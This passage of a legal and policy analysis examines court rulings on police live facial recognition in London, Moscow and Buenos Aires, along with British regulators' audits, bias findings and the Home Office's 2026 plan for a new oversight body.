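The definition also lets the Met identify a hotspot from "operational experience as to future criminality". Dan Squires, the claimants' barrister, said this was too vague and subjective. Holgate and Farbey disagreed. They took the phrase to mean the force's collective knowledge of London, not an individual officer's hunch, and pointed out that the experience must indicate specifically that the area is in the top quarter.

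I would have thought Squires had a point here.

The target is precise, but a judgement based on experience is much harder for an outsider to check than a count of crimes. However, the officer must put the reasons in writing and a more senior officer must accept them. The stop-and-search power that the European Court of Human Rights rejected in 2010 had no such requirement.

### How much of London?

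The claimants wanted to show that the Met could in practice take its cameras almost anywhere busy. They commissioned Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London, to estimate how much of the city the hotspot rule covered. He first estimated that, under the new policy, 47% of London lay in a crime hotspot and another 38% was close enough to count as an access route, a total of 85%. Chiswick replied that Utley had included back gardens, offices and the Thames, and had treated everything within 300 metres of a hotspot as a route into it. By the Met's own model, 25% of London lay in hotspots, and only 7.6% lay in parts of hotspots where it could deploy cameras. Utley then counted only roads and paths, and got 62%.

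These figures are less contradictory than they look. The 7.6% is a share of all the land in London, most of which is not street. By the Met's numbers, it could deploy cameras on about 30% of the land inside hotspots (7.6 divided by 25). If it could also deploy them on a similar share of the land outside hotspots, then hotspots contain about a quarter of all the places in London where cameras could go. That quarter would matter more to a pedestrian than the 7.6%.

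The remaining gap between 25% and Utley's 47% probably comes from the word "or" in the definition. An area can qualify because it has a lot of crime or because crime there is rising quickly. A quarter of London would qualify if the two criteria always covered the same areas, and half would if they never overlapped, so Utley's figure is close to the upper limit. The three scores that Chiswick described do not measure whether crime is rising, so the Met seems to use a narrower test than its policy allows.

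Holgate and Farbey found Utley's percentages "unenlightening" and refused to admit his reports. They said he had examined only one part of the policy and ignored the other limits on deployment, and that the claimants had not challenged the choice of the top quarter instead of, say, the top tenth. He had also not studied how busy the areas were, although the claimants' argument was about busy places. Chiswick's evidence was that cameras at the Westfield shopping centre in Shepherd's Bush detected 97 faces a minute on one day, compared with 9 a minute at Thornton Heath on another. Both were hotspots, but Tower Bridge and Tate Modern were not.

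Their main objection was that, in principle, the size of the area did not show whether the policy was "in accordance with the law". A rule that covers most of a city can still be clear, and one that covers a single street can leave everything to an officer's whim.

This is correct but incomplete, because the test the judges applied is whether a power depends "in practice" on the will of the people who use it. If officers can choose from most of the busy streets in London, the rule may do little to determine which one they choose. Under the Supreme Court judgment that the test comes from, the breadth of a power is also relevant to whether it is foreseeable. But under the same judgment, how much discretion is too much is a question of proportionality, which the claimants had chosen not to argue.

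The judges also excluded two of Carlo's witness statements, which they regarded as mostly opinion and argument, and one of Chiswick's, which replied to evidence they considered irrelevant. They compared the exchange between Utley and Chiswick to a game of ping pong. They indicated more broadly that expert evidence will rarely help in a judicial review, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to use such a case to examine how a technical system works in practice.

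### Why the Met passed where South Wales failed

The Met now had the rules on "who" and "where" that the Court of Appeal had found missing in *Bridges*. Holgate and Farbey emphasised that the rules work together, so a deployment needs a permitted purpose, an eligible watchlist, a permitted location and a finding that it is proportionate. They also thought it "telling" that Squires could not name a specific missing safeguard. He had proposed several when he represented Bridges, including a requirement for reasonable grounds to think that wanted people would be at the location. Neither court in that case had considered them essential.

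| | South Wales Police, 2017–18 | The Met, from September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be listed | Unclear; one document included anyone "where intelligence is required" | Defined categories for each permitted use |
| Where cameras can go | No criteria | Hotspots, protected sites and events, or where there is specific intelligence |
| Watchlist size | 514 and 919 people in the two deployments challenged | 15,537 on average |
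| Faces scanned per deployment | About 10,000 | About 13,000 |

The Met's figures in the last two rows come from the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which intervened in the case. Its statistician analysed 130 deployments between September 2024 and May 2025, which scanned 1.7 million faces. Positive identifications averaged 0.06% of the number of people on the watchlist, or about nine per deployment. The Met had much clearer rules than South Wales Police, but its watchlists were about 17 times as long as the one in Queen Street.

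Squires objected that the rules did not require a connection between the people on a watchlist and the place where it was used, so someone who lived and offended in south-west London could be on a watchlist in the north-east. The judges replied that the types of crime approved for the hotspot did connect some groups to it. The Met's barrister, Anya Proops, accepted that there was no such connection for suspected serious criminals, people wanted by the courts or offenders under joint supervision. The judges said this did not matter to innocent passers-by, because once a watchlist contains some people the cameras might find, adding others causes "no more or less intrusion" on everyone else.

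That is true of the scan, but not of false alerts. The judges had cited Mansfield's figures, in which a list ten times as long produces ten times as many false alerts. The effect is small at the threshold the Met now uses, but it gives a passer-by a reason to care how long the list is.

### Intrusion and protest

The Equality and Human Rights Commission described live facial recognition as mass surveillance. It asked the judges to treat the technology as more intrusive than the Court of Appeal had in 2020, and therefore to require more precise rules. The judges refused because the technology still worked the same way. They added that, unlike the targets of a phone tap, people who were scanned but not on the watchlist were of no interest to the police.

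South Wales Police scanned about 500,000 faces in roughly two years, whereas Big Brother Watch says the Met scanned 4.2 million in 2025. Holgate and Farbey repeated the Court of Appeal's point about the mass capture of uninvolved people, but did not discuss whether scanning many more faces should count for more.

Carlo's own complaint was about protest. She had decided not to attend a republican demonstration at the King's Coronation after the Met announced that it would use facial recognition there. The Commission argued that the police should need a stronger justification to use the cameras at protests. Holgate and Farbey accepted that the cameras might deter people from protesting. The policy tells authorising officers to consider this risk but still lets them approve the cameras, and the judges thought that instruction was enough.

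Carlo also described seeing an officer try to stop a passer-by for covering their face near the cameras at London Bridge. The officer accepted that covering the face was legal but called it suspicious. If officers commonly do this, people cannot easily avoid being scanned even when they see the signs. The judges excluded the account because it concerned officers' behaviour, and the case was only about the policy's contents.

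### What the court did not decide

Several of the most important questions about the Met's cameras were not before the court:

- **Proportionality.** The claimants did not argue that the benefits of the cameras failed to justify the intrusion.
- **The equality duty.** They did not rely on it. Squires suggested that the Met might use the cameras disproportionately in areas with large ethnic minority populations, but the judges said that he had "no more than faintly asserted" this.
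- **Any particular deployment.** Thompson had settled his claim about London Bridge. The judges agreed that the Met seemed to have used the same watchlist in different places, because some lists were exactly the same size, but they could not rule on this because the claimants had not included it in their case.
- **Permanent cameras.** The judges declined to consider where these might lead, calling it speculation, although the Met had already installed some in Croydon.

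They also heard very little about accuracy. They did not see the text of Mansfield's report and relied on Chiswick's description of it, which the claimants did not dispute. Chiswick said the report found no statistically significant differences by race or sex. They did receive figures on false alerts, which made up 2.1% of the Met's alerts from January to early September 2024. None of the 453 alerts in the rest of that year was false, and there were 12 false alerts between January and 10 October 2025. The improvement began around the time of the new policy, but a more likely explanation is that the Met had raised its threshold in July 2024.

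William Page, a teaching fellow at Birmingham Law School, argues on the legal blog Inforrm that because the challenge was narrow, the court only partly examined the legality of the Met's practice. He calls the failure to develop the discrimination argument a missed opportunity. He also cites the legal scholar Daragh Murray's point that the court considered whether the Met's use of the cameras was foreseeable, but not whether it was necessary.

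Judges in a judicial review can answer only the question that the parties put to them, so Page's criticism is mostly of the claimants, who may have had good reasons for their choice. Squires had won on clarity in *Bridges* and lost on proportionality, and a lower court would probably have followed the Court of Appeal on both. But the police can fix a lack of clarity by writing better rules, and the Met did so before the case was heard.

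The ruling is also narrower than the Met made it sound. Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* quotes the Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, as saying the court had been clear that "our use of Live Facial Recognition is lawful". The judges found that the policy had not breached the claimants' rights, but they did not examine whether officers follow it or whether the results justify scanning millions of people.

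Thompson said on the day of the judgment that he would appeal, according to Big Brother Watch's *Responding to live facial recognition judgment*, and the group began raising money for the appeal. The ruling stands for now. An appeal needs a court's permission, and it is unclear whether Thompson has received it.

### More cameras after the ruling

The Met began its Croydon pilot in October 2025, three months before the hearing. It mounted cameras on lampposts and other street fixtures, and staff monitored them remotely while officers waited nearby to stop people. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports 173 arrests among the more than 470,000 people who passed, including that of a registered sex offender who later received a two-year prison sentence. That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people scanned, compared with about one for every 3,100 in the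 Met's deployments in the year to September 2025, so the fixed cameras seem to have led to arrests at about the same rate as the vans.

In June 2026, two months after the judgment, the Met announced that it would put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. Rowley argued that policing would fail if it were "not allowed to keep pace with criminals through technology", according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026). Big Brother Watch asked the Met to wait for Parliament to legislate. By October the plan included permanent cameras on Oxford Street from December, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), a digest of press reports.

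Fixed cameras fit the 2024 policy less well than vans do. An officer has to apply to use the cameras at a particular place and time, and explain why. If the cameras are always there, and the hotspot score uses three years of crime data, the same application could succeed week after week. A time limit was one of the safeguards the Supreme Court relied on when it approved a stop-and-search power in 2015. *Thompson and Carlo* does not settle whether repeated authorisations are enough or whether a permanent camera needs its own rules.

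The Met's other new project is further from what the judges approved. In November 2026 it began a six-month trial of operator-initiated facial recognition, which, according to Privacy International (2026), lets 100 officers identify people on the spot with their mobile devices. The officers can photograph a suspect without consent and search a database of one million custody images, according to Crow's Nest's *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…* (2026). That database is more than 60 times the size of the average watchlist in the Commission's analysis.

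The policy that Holgate and Farbey upheld covers cameras that scan for people on a watchlist at approved places. An officer using facial recognition on a phone chooses whose face to search, wherever they meet. The phone trial may have detailed rules, but the ruling does not show that they would be good enough. A phone search might not have helped Thompson at London Bridge either. If the database included a custody photograph of his brother, a second search could have produced the same wrong match and made the officers more confident in it.

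## Britain's regulators and the plan to replace them with one body

The High Court ruled only on the Met's written policy. A regulator can investigate, without waiting for someone to sue, whether officers follow that policy and whether their software treats people equally. Several British bodies have some say over police facial recognition. The Home Office's *Options assessment*, which accompanied the 2025 consultation, called this arrangement fragmented and difficult to understand.

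### What each body can compel

| Body | What it oversees | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | Use of personal data, by the police and everyone else | Information, an audit, a change to the processing or an end to it, a fine |
| Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner | Police use of DNA and fingerprints; the government's Surveillance Camera Code | Nothing, where facial recognition is concerned |
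| Equality and Human Rights Commission | Equality law, including the public sector equality duty | Information, and steps to correct a breach, which a court can enforce |
| Police inspectorate | How well forces do their work | Access to information and premises, but no change of practice |
| Forensic Science Regulator | The quality of forensic work in criminal cases | Information, and a halt to forensic work that puts justice at risk |

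The ICO has the strongest powers over live facial recognition, and can insist on an audit even if a force objects. Its remit includes bias, because data protection law requires personal data to be accurate and processing to be fair.

The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner has the most relevant title, but on facial recognition he can only advise and report. Governments have also been slow to fill the post. William Webster, a professor at the University of Stirling, took it up on 1 November 2025. By then the biometrics half of the job had been vacant for just under a year, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*.

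The other three have mostly played a marginal role. The Equality and Human Rights Commission intervened unsuccessfully in *Thompson and Carlo*. The inspectorate can see a force's files but has to rely on publicity and persuasion to change anything. The Forensic Science Regulator can stop unsafe forensic work, but an alert that leads officers to a wanted man in the street is rarely evidence at his trial, so most live facial recognition probably falls outside the Regulator's concerns.

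### The ICO's opinions and audits

The ICO first looked closely at police use in 2019, when it investigated the trials in London and South Wales and sent staff to watch several deployments. It would normally have finished with recommendations to the two forces, but it decided that its advice mattered to any force considering the technology and issued a formal opinion addressed to all of them (ICO, 2019). A second opinion, in June 2021, covered companies and other public bodies that used live facial recognition in public places. Local Government Lawyer reported that the ICO had examined a group of these organisations and found none that fully complied with data protection law.

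An opinion explains how the Commissioner interprets the law but does not order anyone to do anything. The ICO was similarly restrained in *Bridges*, where it criticised the force's impact assessment only as an intervener in someone else's lawsuit. *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* lists the ICO's significant work on biometrics in law enforcement. The only enforcement action on that list is a 2022 notice against Clearview AI, an American company.

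The first audit of police facial recognition came in August 2025, eight years after South Wales Police began its trials. It covered live use in South Wales and retrospective searches by South Wales Police and neighbouring Gwent Police. Both forces agreed to the audit and its scope in advance. The ICO's *South Wales Police and Gwent Police Data protection audit report* (2025) describes how auditors read selected policies, interviewed staff, inspected records and watched demonstrations of the technology. They asked whether each use was necessary and proportionate, and whether the systems' design met expectations of fairness and accuracy. They did not measure how often the software misidentified people.

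The auditors gave both kinds of use the top rating, "high" assurance. They found that South Wales Police could show a lawful source for its watchlist images, collected no more data than it needed, and told the public clearly what it was doing. They made 17 recommendations, two of them high priority. They mainly wanted improvements to paperwork, such as recording retention periods consistently, numbering document versions and reviewing policies on time. The auditors also watched the forces' pilot of operator-initiated facial recognition, but gave only informal feedback because it was so new.

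This was a good result for a force that had lost in the Court of Appeal five years earlier, but it was unrepresentative. The ICO went on to audit three more forces, publishing its results for Essex and Leicestershire in March 2026 and for West Yorkshire in June. Its overall report in August found compliance "inconsistent", according to Winson in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*. Of the ICO's 107 recommendations across the five forces, 17 went to South Wales and Gwent, so the other three must have received 90, an average of 30 each.

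The ICO also told forces to make sure senior people were in charge of facial recognition and staff understood their roles, and to record where images came from and who received them. It wanted forces to check their systems for accuracy and bias, and to stop keeping images for retrospective searches longer than necessary. Emily Keaney, the ICO's deputy commissioner, said that "significant improvements are still needed" (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*).

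Live use complied better than retrospective use. One likely reason is that campaigners had sued over live cameras twice, and the College of Policing had written national guidance on them after the first case. Retrospective searches are much less visible, so they have attracted less of this pressure.

The forces accepted all 107 recommendations, at least in part, and the ICO announced no fine or enforcement notice. There is a reasonable case for avoiding penalties, because a force that expects help may open its files more willingly than one that expects a fine, and any fine would come out of public money. But a force can accept only part of a recommendation without any immediate consequence, and outsiders would struggle to notice because the ICO publishes summaries of its audits, not the full recommendations.

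The Met is not among the audited forces. When the ICO (2025) announced its first audit, it named the Met as one of the forces it would examine next, but the audits it had published by August 2026 account for all five forces in its overall report, and none was of the Met. This is a large gap because the Met scans millions of faces a year. It is unclear whether the ICO formally postponed the audit, or why. The judicial review of the Met's policy, which ran until April 2026, may explain this, but the ICO could have audited the force's practice while the judges considered its policy.

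### The bias that nobody reported

Police forces across the UK search the Police National Database with software from the German company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software for the Home Office and found statistically significant differences in error rates between White people and Black or Asian people, and between sexes and age groups, according to Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance*. The Home Office disclosed these findings in December 2025, among the documents for its consultation.

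The differences were large at some settings. The Guardian reported the laboratory's false positive rates at a low threshold as 5.5% for Black people, 4% for Asian people and 0.04%, or one search in 2,500, for White people. A false positive here means that the software suggests a candidate when the person sought is not in the database. The rate for Black women was 9.9%, or about one search in ten.

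The Home Office said the problem arose only in limited circumstances. That is consistent with the laboratory's figures, since raising the threshold removes many false candidates, as it does for live systems. But a retrospective search is meant to produce leads, so investigators have a reason to keep the threshold low. A false candidate does less immediate harm than a false alert in the street, because an officer compares the photographs before anyone goes to a suspect's door. The harm depends on how carefully the officer compares them, and an innocent person may never learn that she was a candidate.

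The ICO learned of the bias in the last week of November 2025, days before the public did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), Keaney called it "disappointing that we had not previously been told about this", given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and police. She asked the Home Office for urgent clarity. More than three months later, the ICO wrote in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) that it was "in ongoing dialogue" with the department. It had not announced any enforcement action.

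The existing law worked in one respect. *Bridges* requires public bodies to find out whether their software is biased, and the Home Office had commissioned a test that clearly showed bias. The failure came after the test, because data protection law requires organisations to report serious leaks and losses of personal data to the ICO, but not to report that a system makes more mistakes about one group than another. A regulator that relies on regular contact therefore depends on the people responsible to tell it about bias.

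The ICO's audits would not necessarily have found the fault either. Three months before the ICO heard about the national database, its auditors looked at fairness and accuracy, among other things, in South Wales and Gwent's retrospective searches and gave them a high rating. The two forces may have used different software for those searches, so this does not prove that the auditors missed the same fault. But interviews and document reviews can reveal bias only if someone has already measured and recorded it.

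The Home Office has since tested a replacement, which it describes as highly accurate and without bias. Forces can start using it in 2027. If they keep running 25,000 searches a month until then, they will have run more than 300,000 with the old software after the government disclosed its faults.

### Why Essex stopped its cameras

Essex Police began regular use of live facial recognition in August 2024, four years after the Court of Appeal told police to check their software for bias. The force used a system from the Israeli company Corsight. In May 2025 Big Brother Watch obtained the force's equality impact assessment through a freedom of information request, and experts called it incoherent. According to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* (2026), the assessment relied entirely on tests of algorithms that other companies made and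 other forces used. Big Brother Watch argued that the force had probably breached the equality duty.

That argument looks strong after *Bridges*, because a test of one product is weak evidence about a different one. But no regulator had stopped Essex Police from starting, and by the time the force paused it had scanned 2.5 million faces, according to Big Brother Watch. Essex counts more than 120 arrests, or about one for every 20,000 faces, compared with one for every 3,100 in the Met's deployments in the year to September 2025.

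Essex Police commissioned two independent tests, one from the University of Cambridge and one from the National Physical Laboratory. The Cambridge results, which arrived first, showed that the system was better at recognising men on the watchlist than women, and significantly better at recognising Black people than people from other ethnic groups. The force then paused its deployments.

The force last deployed the cameras on 26 August 2025, and they were already off when the ICO's auditors visited in November. News of the pause came out with the ICO's audit in March 2026. The ICO told the force to reduce the risks before using the cameras again. It deserves some credit for making the pause public, but the force itself decided to stop.

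The Cambridge finding concerns a different kind of unfairness from the one on the Police National Database. The laboratory's test of that database found more false matches for innocent Black people. In Essex, the cameras correctly identified a larger share of the Black people police were looking for than of the White people. Matt Bland, a criminologist who worked on the Cambridge study, thought this should be investigated further. Whether being more likely to be identified harms someone depends on why they are on the watchlist, since watchlists also include missing people, who it would be better to find.

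The laboratory's results, which arrived three months later, also showed that the system recognised Black men best and White men worst, but the difference was not statistically significant. A spokesperson for the force said this suggested no statistically relevant bias. The two studies conflict less than that implies, because a non-significant result in the same direction weakly supports the first finding. The county's data ethics committee sensibly advised the force to use both reports without favouring either.

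Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) explains how the force then chose its settings. Paul Taylor, the chief scientific adviser to the police, recommended a threshold of at least 50, except in exceptional cases, to limit false alerts. He advised against going above 55 because the cameras would miss too many dangerous people. Essex chose 55, which the laboratory had judged equitable. In March the force said it was confident it could start deploying the cameras again.

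A higher threshold makes false alerts rarer and fairer, but Essex acknowledges that a lower one may reduce the disparity in correct identifications. A force can therefore make its system fairer to innocent passers-by while making it less even-handed among suspects. A simple requirement to "test for bias" would not resolve this conflict. Most people would probably give priority to the innocent, but someone has to decide how much disparity of each kind is acceptable.

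The force says neither study found that the algorithm disproportionately misidentifies people. That is a fair summary at a threshold of 55, but not at 50 with a long watchlist, where the software failed the laboratory's test. The force also says it does not routinely collect demographic data about its watchlists, because it chooses people using crime data and intelligence. The ICO has told all forces to test for discrimination arising from the make-up of watchlists, which is difficult without such data.

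The evidence from Essex about the older law is mixed. *Bridges* had some effect, since the force cites case law as one reason for commissioning the tests and stopped scanning when the first result was bad. But it took a campaign group, a freedom of information request and a year of scanning before the force had test results for its own software, which a regulator could have asked for on the first day.

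### The plan of November 2026

The Home Office consulted on a new law from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. It received 1,261 completed online responses and 588 by email, but did not treat them as representative of the public, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). In its separate national survey, two in three people supported police use of facial recognition. In the ICO's own research, 53% of respondents named accuracy among the most important things to regulate, more than named officer training or safeguards against bias.

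The government published its response on 4 November 2026. The government intends to legislate through the Police Reform Bill, which it had not introduced in Parliament by 17 November. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the law will cover police and other public bodies, give them specific powers and duties, and create an independent oversight body to monitor compliance and enforce standards.

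The consultation proposed to build the new body from only two of the five regulators in the table, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner and the Forensic Science Regulator. The November response refers more generally to consolidating and expanding existing oversight roles. If the government keeps to the original proposal, the ICO, the equality commission and the inspectorate would remain, and the five bodies would become four.

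The new body's strongest power would be to take a police force to court. In extreme cases, the Home Office says, a judge could grant an injunction stopping the force from using the technology. The ICO can already order a force to stop processing people's data, so an injunction would add less than it seems. But the ICO has to argue from broad principles, such as whether scanning a crowd was "strictly necessary". A specialist body with detailed rules could point to the specific rule a force had broken.

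The new body could also examine matters that the judges in *Thompson and Carlo* left out, such as how officers behave near the cameras and whether the Met reuses watchlists in different places. An inspector could watch a deployment and compare the lists, and nobody would have to prove that a camera had scanned them or raise money for an appeal.

The government also plans to require by law that police use be proportionate and "intelligence led". Officers could use the technology only when they believe that wanted people could be in the area. Bridges's lawyers had asked for something similar, but the rule's effect will depend heavily on its wording. An average Met watchlist has more than 15,000 people on it, so an officer could nearly always believe that at least one of them could be on Oxford Street. A rule that required grounds to expect particular people, or most of the people on the list,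 would change how the Met works.

Ministers have also hinted at limits on the watchlist. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, said she would not expect police to use the technology to find her over an unpaid parking fine, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. Setting a minimum level of seriousness for offences might keep some people wanted by the courts off the watchlist.

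Every technology that police use would need independent testing for bias by age, sex and race. This would make explicit a requirement that the Court of Appeal inferred from the equality duty, and would have identified the problem in Essex before the first deployment there. The government has promised a statutory code of practice for police, written in consultation with the new body, and a separate code for shops and other businesses that use facial recognition against crime.

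In January 2026, before the consultation had closed, the Home Office announced that it would increase the number of live facial recognition vans from 10 to 50. Big Brother Watch had asked for police to stop using the technology until the government had heard the responses. Once the Home Office has bought the vans, it may find it harder to write rules that would prevent police from using them.

### What the plan leaves open

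Webster welcomed the response on 17 November, and said that a single oversight body should help to clear up a "cluttered regulatory landscape". In the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he also listed what he still did not know:

- which safeguards Parliament will put in the statute, and which the government will leave to the code
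- how the law will measure necessity and proportionality
- who will decide whether a particular technology works and is acceptable
- what "meaningful oversight" will involve in practice
- how national technical and operational standards will emerge
- how anyone will enforce the rules against businesses
- whether the new body will have enough resources

The injunction's effectiveness may depend on which rules are in the statute and which are in the code. The ICO points out that regulators usually cannot enforce a code of practice directly and instead enforce the legislation behind it. If the statute requires only that use be proportionate, and the limits on watchlists and locations are all in the code, a force could argue that it had departed from the code but not broken the law. Parliament could avoid this by putting the main limits in the statute or by making compliance with the code compulsory.

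Webster's question about who judges each technology raises the same problem as Essex. The government has promised independent testing for bias but has not said what result would bar a system from use. At present, police guidance suggests a maximum false alert rate, the laboratory decides what counts as equitable, and a chief constable picks the threshold. A law that only required a test would allow a force to publish a bad result and keep using the system, as the equality duty already does.

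The ICO's main concern is its own place in the new system. It supports more specific rules, but insists that they build on data protection law and not replace it. If two regulators oversee the same camera, one might approve a deployment that the other considers unlawful, and a member of the public might not know where to complain. The ICO therefore wants a statutory right to be consulted on any code, and would prefer ministers to write it and Parliament to approve it. The EU allows police data to flow freely to Britain because it considers British protection adequate, and the ICO warns that the EU could change its mind if the new law weakened the ICO's oversight.

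A regulator has an interest in defending its own powers, but the risk of conflicting decisions is real. The ICO's record is a less convincing argument for keeping it central. It has had most of the powers it needed since 2018, yet it did not audit a force until 2025 and learned about the worst known bias from the people responsible for it. But it also oversees hospitals, councils and shops, and police increasingly use other people's cameras and databases. A body that oversaw only law enforcement might lose track of images as they pass between police and others.

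A more fundamental disagreement is over how general the law should be. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wants a technology-neutral framework that covers any tool for identifying, profiling or drawing inferences about people, and extends to bodies such as the tax authority. Webster expects facial recognition to move into body-worn cameras and drones, and wants Parliament to be able to add new technologies later. The ICO replies that a framework broad enough to cover every future technology might add little to data protection law, which is already technology-neutral.

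The ICO is probably right that the benefit comes from specific rules. A general law would not have settled the questions about watchlists and locations that decided *Bridges*. But rules specific to vans would be little use for facial recognition on an officer's phone. The government's proposal to let Parliament add technologies is a sensible compromise if Parliament acts quickly, but the nine years between the first South Wales trials and this plan suggest that it may not.

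Campaigners have won part of what they asked for. JUSTICE wanted a regulator that could investigate, compel information, issue notices and seek injunctions, and the government has promised at least the power to seek injunctions. Liberty, which supported Bridges's case, wanted legislation to list the purposes police can use the technology for, and a body that was independent and properly funded. It also asked for independent authorisation, which the Home Office did not mention in its November announcement. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* goes furthest, asking for the new body to approve or refuse each request to use live facial recognition.

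Under advance approval, forces would no longer authorise their own deployments. The new body could have managed this at the Met's recent pace of 203 deployments a year, or about four a week. Fifty vans going out three times a week would need 7,800 approvals a year, and a permanent camera on Oxford Street does not have separate deployments to approve. The new body would need a large staff to consider that many requests properly, or it would have to approve them in batches, with much less attention to each street and watchlist.

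## Moscow and Buenos Aires: courts that examined actual use

Moscow and Buenos Aires both ran live facial recognition on citywide camera networks. The Russian government would not say how police had used it, and officials in Buenos Aires gave an account that turned out to be wrong, so the judges had to establish the facts before they could apply the law. The British courts did not have to do this, because South Wales Police accepted that it had scanned Edward Bridges and the judges in *Thompson and Carlo* reviewed a written policy.

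### A cardboard figure in the Moscow metro

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) reports that Moscow connected more than 3,000 street cameras to a live facial recognition system in 2017. The city added cameras in the metro in spring 2018, and by September 2020 all of its roughly 175,000 cameras had the technology.

On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced up to five years in prison for repeatedly breaking the rules on public protest. The figure held a banner about Kotov's case. Nobody claimed that Glukhin had blocked the way, damaged anything or threatened anyone.

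The metro police's anti-extremism unit found photographs and a video of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel. Nothing in them gave his name, but within two days officers had his name and home address. They also collected CCTV recordings from stations he had passed through. On 30 August they went to his home, did not find him, and arrested him about an hour later at a metro station. Glukhin said the officers told him that the metro's facial recognition cameras had identified him.

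In Russia, a person can protest alone without notifying the authorities, unless they use a "quickly (de)assembled object". A Moscow court decided that the cardboard figure was such an object because it had a prop, and fined Glukhin 20,000 roubles, about €283. He lost his appeal that October and took the case to Strasbourg.

### Proof without records

Glukhin could not prove that police had used facial recognition on him. Russian law did not require them to record its use, or to show any record to the person concerned. The police report said only that officers had identified him through "operational-search activities", and the Russian courts gave little attention to his complaint about this.

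The judges in Strasbourg asked the Russian government about the technology. The government did not deny using it and offered no other explanation for how officers had identified a stranger so quickly. In defending the police, it cited a decree on metro cameras that could detect and identify "target persons", and the judges read this as an implicit admission. They also relied on a report by OVD-Info, a Russian human rights media project, which described many cases in which police traced protesters after an event but left the technology out of the paperwork. The judges concluded that police had used facial recognition twice, first to identify Glukhin from the online pictures and then to find him in the metro.

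The evidence for the second use is weaker. Officers already knew where Glukhin lived, so they might have found him near his home without the cameras. The government also said his name was not on any list of wanted persons, so it is unclear how a live system could have identified him. The judges did not discuss this point.

The judges' approach is still reasonable, because only the police knew what they had done. If the court had insisted on records, a government could have defeated any such claim by not keeping records. But the judges limited their conclusion to the circumstances of this case, and a government that gave a credible alternative explanation might win a similar case.

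### How strict the court was

One of the two rights Glukhin relied on was freedom of expression, which Article 10 of the Convention protects. The judges doubted that anyone could have foreseen that the rule on objects covered a cardboard figure, but they did not base their decision on this. They found that the authorities had violated Article 10 by punishing a peaceful protest only because Glukhin had not given notice, without considering whether it had caused any harm.

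The judges had "strong doubts" that Russian law was clear enough to satisfy Article 8, which protects private life. The law allowed police to process biometric data "in connection with the administration of justice", which could mean any court case. It did not limit the purposes for which police could use facial recognition or the people they could look for, and the government could not point to any procedure for authorising or supervising its use. South Wales Police had left similar gaps, but had written down some limits.

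The Strasbourg judges decided *Glukhin* on whether the interference was "necessary in a democratic society", the Convention's wording for proportionality, whereas *Bridges* was decided on the lack of clear rules. They considered facial recognition particularly intrusive and said that its live use needed "the highest level of justification". Data about a protest also reveal political opinions, which the law protects more strongly than most personal information. Russia's only justification was a minor offence that its own law did not classify as a crime. The judges added that using the technology to arrest peaceful protesters could discourage others from protesting. They found that even the search of the online pictures met no "pressing social need", and that the use of live cameras was harder to justify.

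This is much stronger language than that of the Court of Appeal, which had called the effect on Bridges negligible. But the rulings do not directly conflict, because Bridges was a passer-by whose face scan the system discarded, whereas the police were looking for Glukhin and then arrested him. The Strasbourg judges did not decide whether scanning the other passengers in Moscow had violated their rights.

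The court also declined to say whether facial recognition is justified in general, and accepted that fighting organised crime and terrorism depends heavily on modern methods of identification. Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, describes the ruling as treating the technology as highly intrusive but not inconsistent with fundamental rights. Under the judgment, a police force with adequate rules could probably continue using live cameras to look for a suspected murderer. Using them to find someone who had failed to give notice of a peaceful protest would be much harder to justify.

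### A judgment that Russia could ignore

The seven judges ruled unanimously for Glukhin on 4 July 2023. They awarded him €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs, and the judgment became final three months later.

Russia had left the Convention on 16 September 2022, before the court ruled. The court could still decide the case because the events happened before that date, and it held that Russia still had a duty to cooperate. But the Russian government had stopped communicating with the court about the case in March 2022, and in June Russia passed a law against enforcing any Strasbourg judgment that took effect after 15 March.

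The court cannot force a state to pay compensation or change its laws. It relies on pressure from the other members of the Council of Europe, and Russia no longer belonged to that organisation. The judgment is therefore more likely to affect states still bound by the Convention, including the UK, whose courts must take Strasbourg rulings into account, and Hungary, which in 2025 allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned protests.

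### The fugitive finder in Buenos Aires

Buenos Aires started its *Sistema de Reconocimiento Facial de Prófugos*, a live facial recognition system for finding fugitives, in April 2019. The civil rights group ADC had asked the city's security ministry about the system before the launch, according to its *#ConMiCaraNo* (2019). The ministry asked for more time, started the system on 24 April, and answered on 21 May.

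The fullest account of how the Buenos Aires system worked is in Judge Elena Liberatori's 2022 judgment in *O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA* (Juzgado de 1ra Instancia en lo Contencioso Administrativo y Tributario Nº 4). Every morning at seven, the system downloaded changes to the CONARC, a national database of people wanted by the courts. The database had no photographs, so the system sent each new identity number to the national identity registry, which returned a photograph of the person's face. The software could run on 300 of the city's 9,500 cameras at a time. When it reported a match, staff at a monitoring centre alerted an officer nearby, who stopped the person, checked their identity and asked the court that had issued the warrant what to do.

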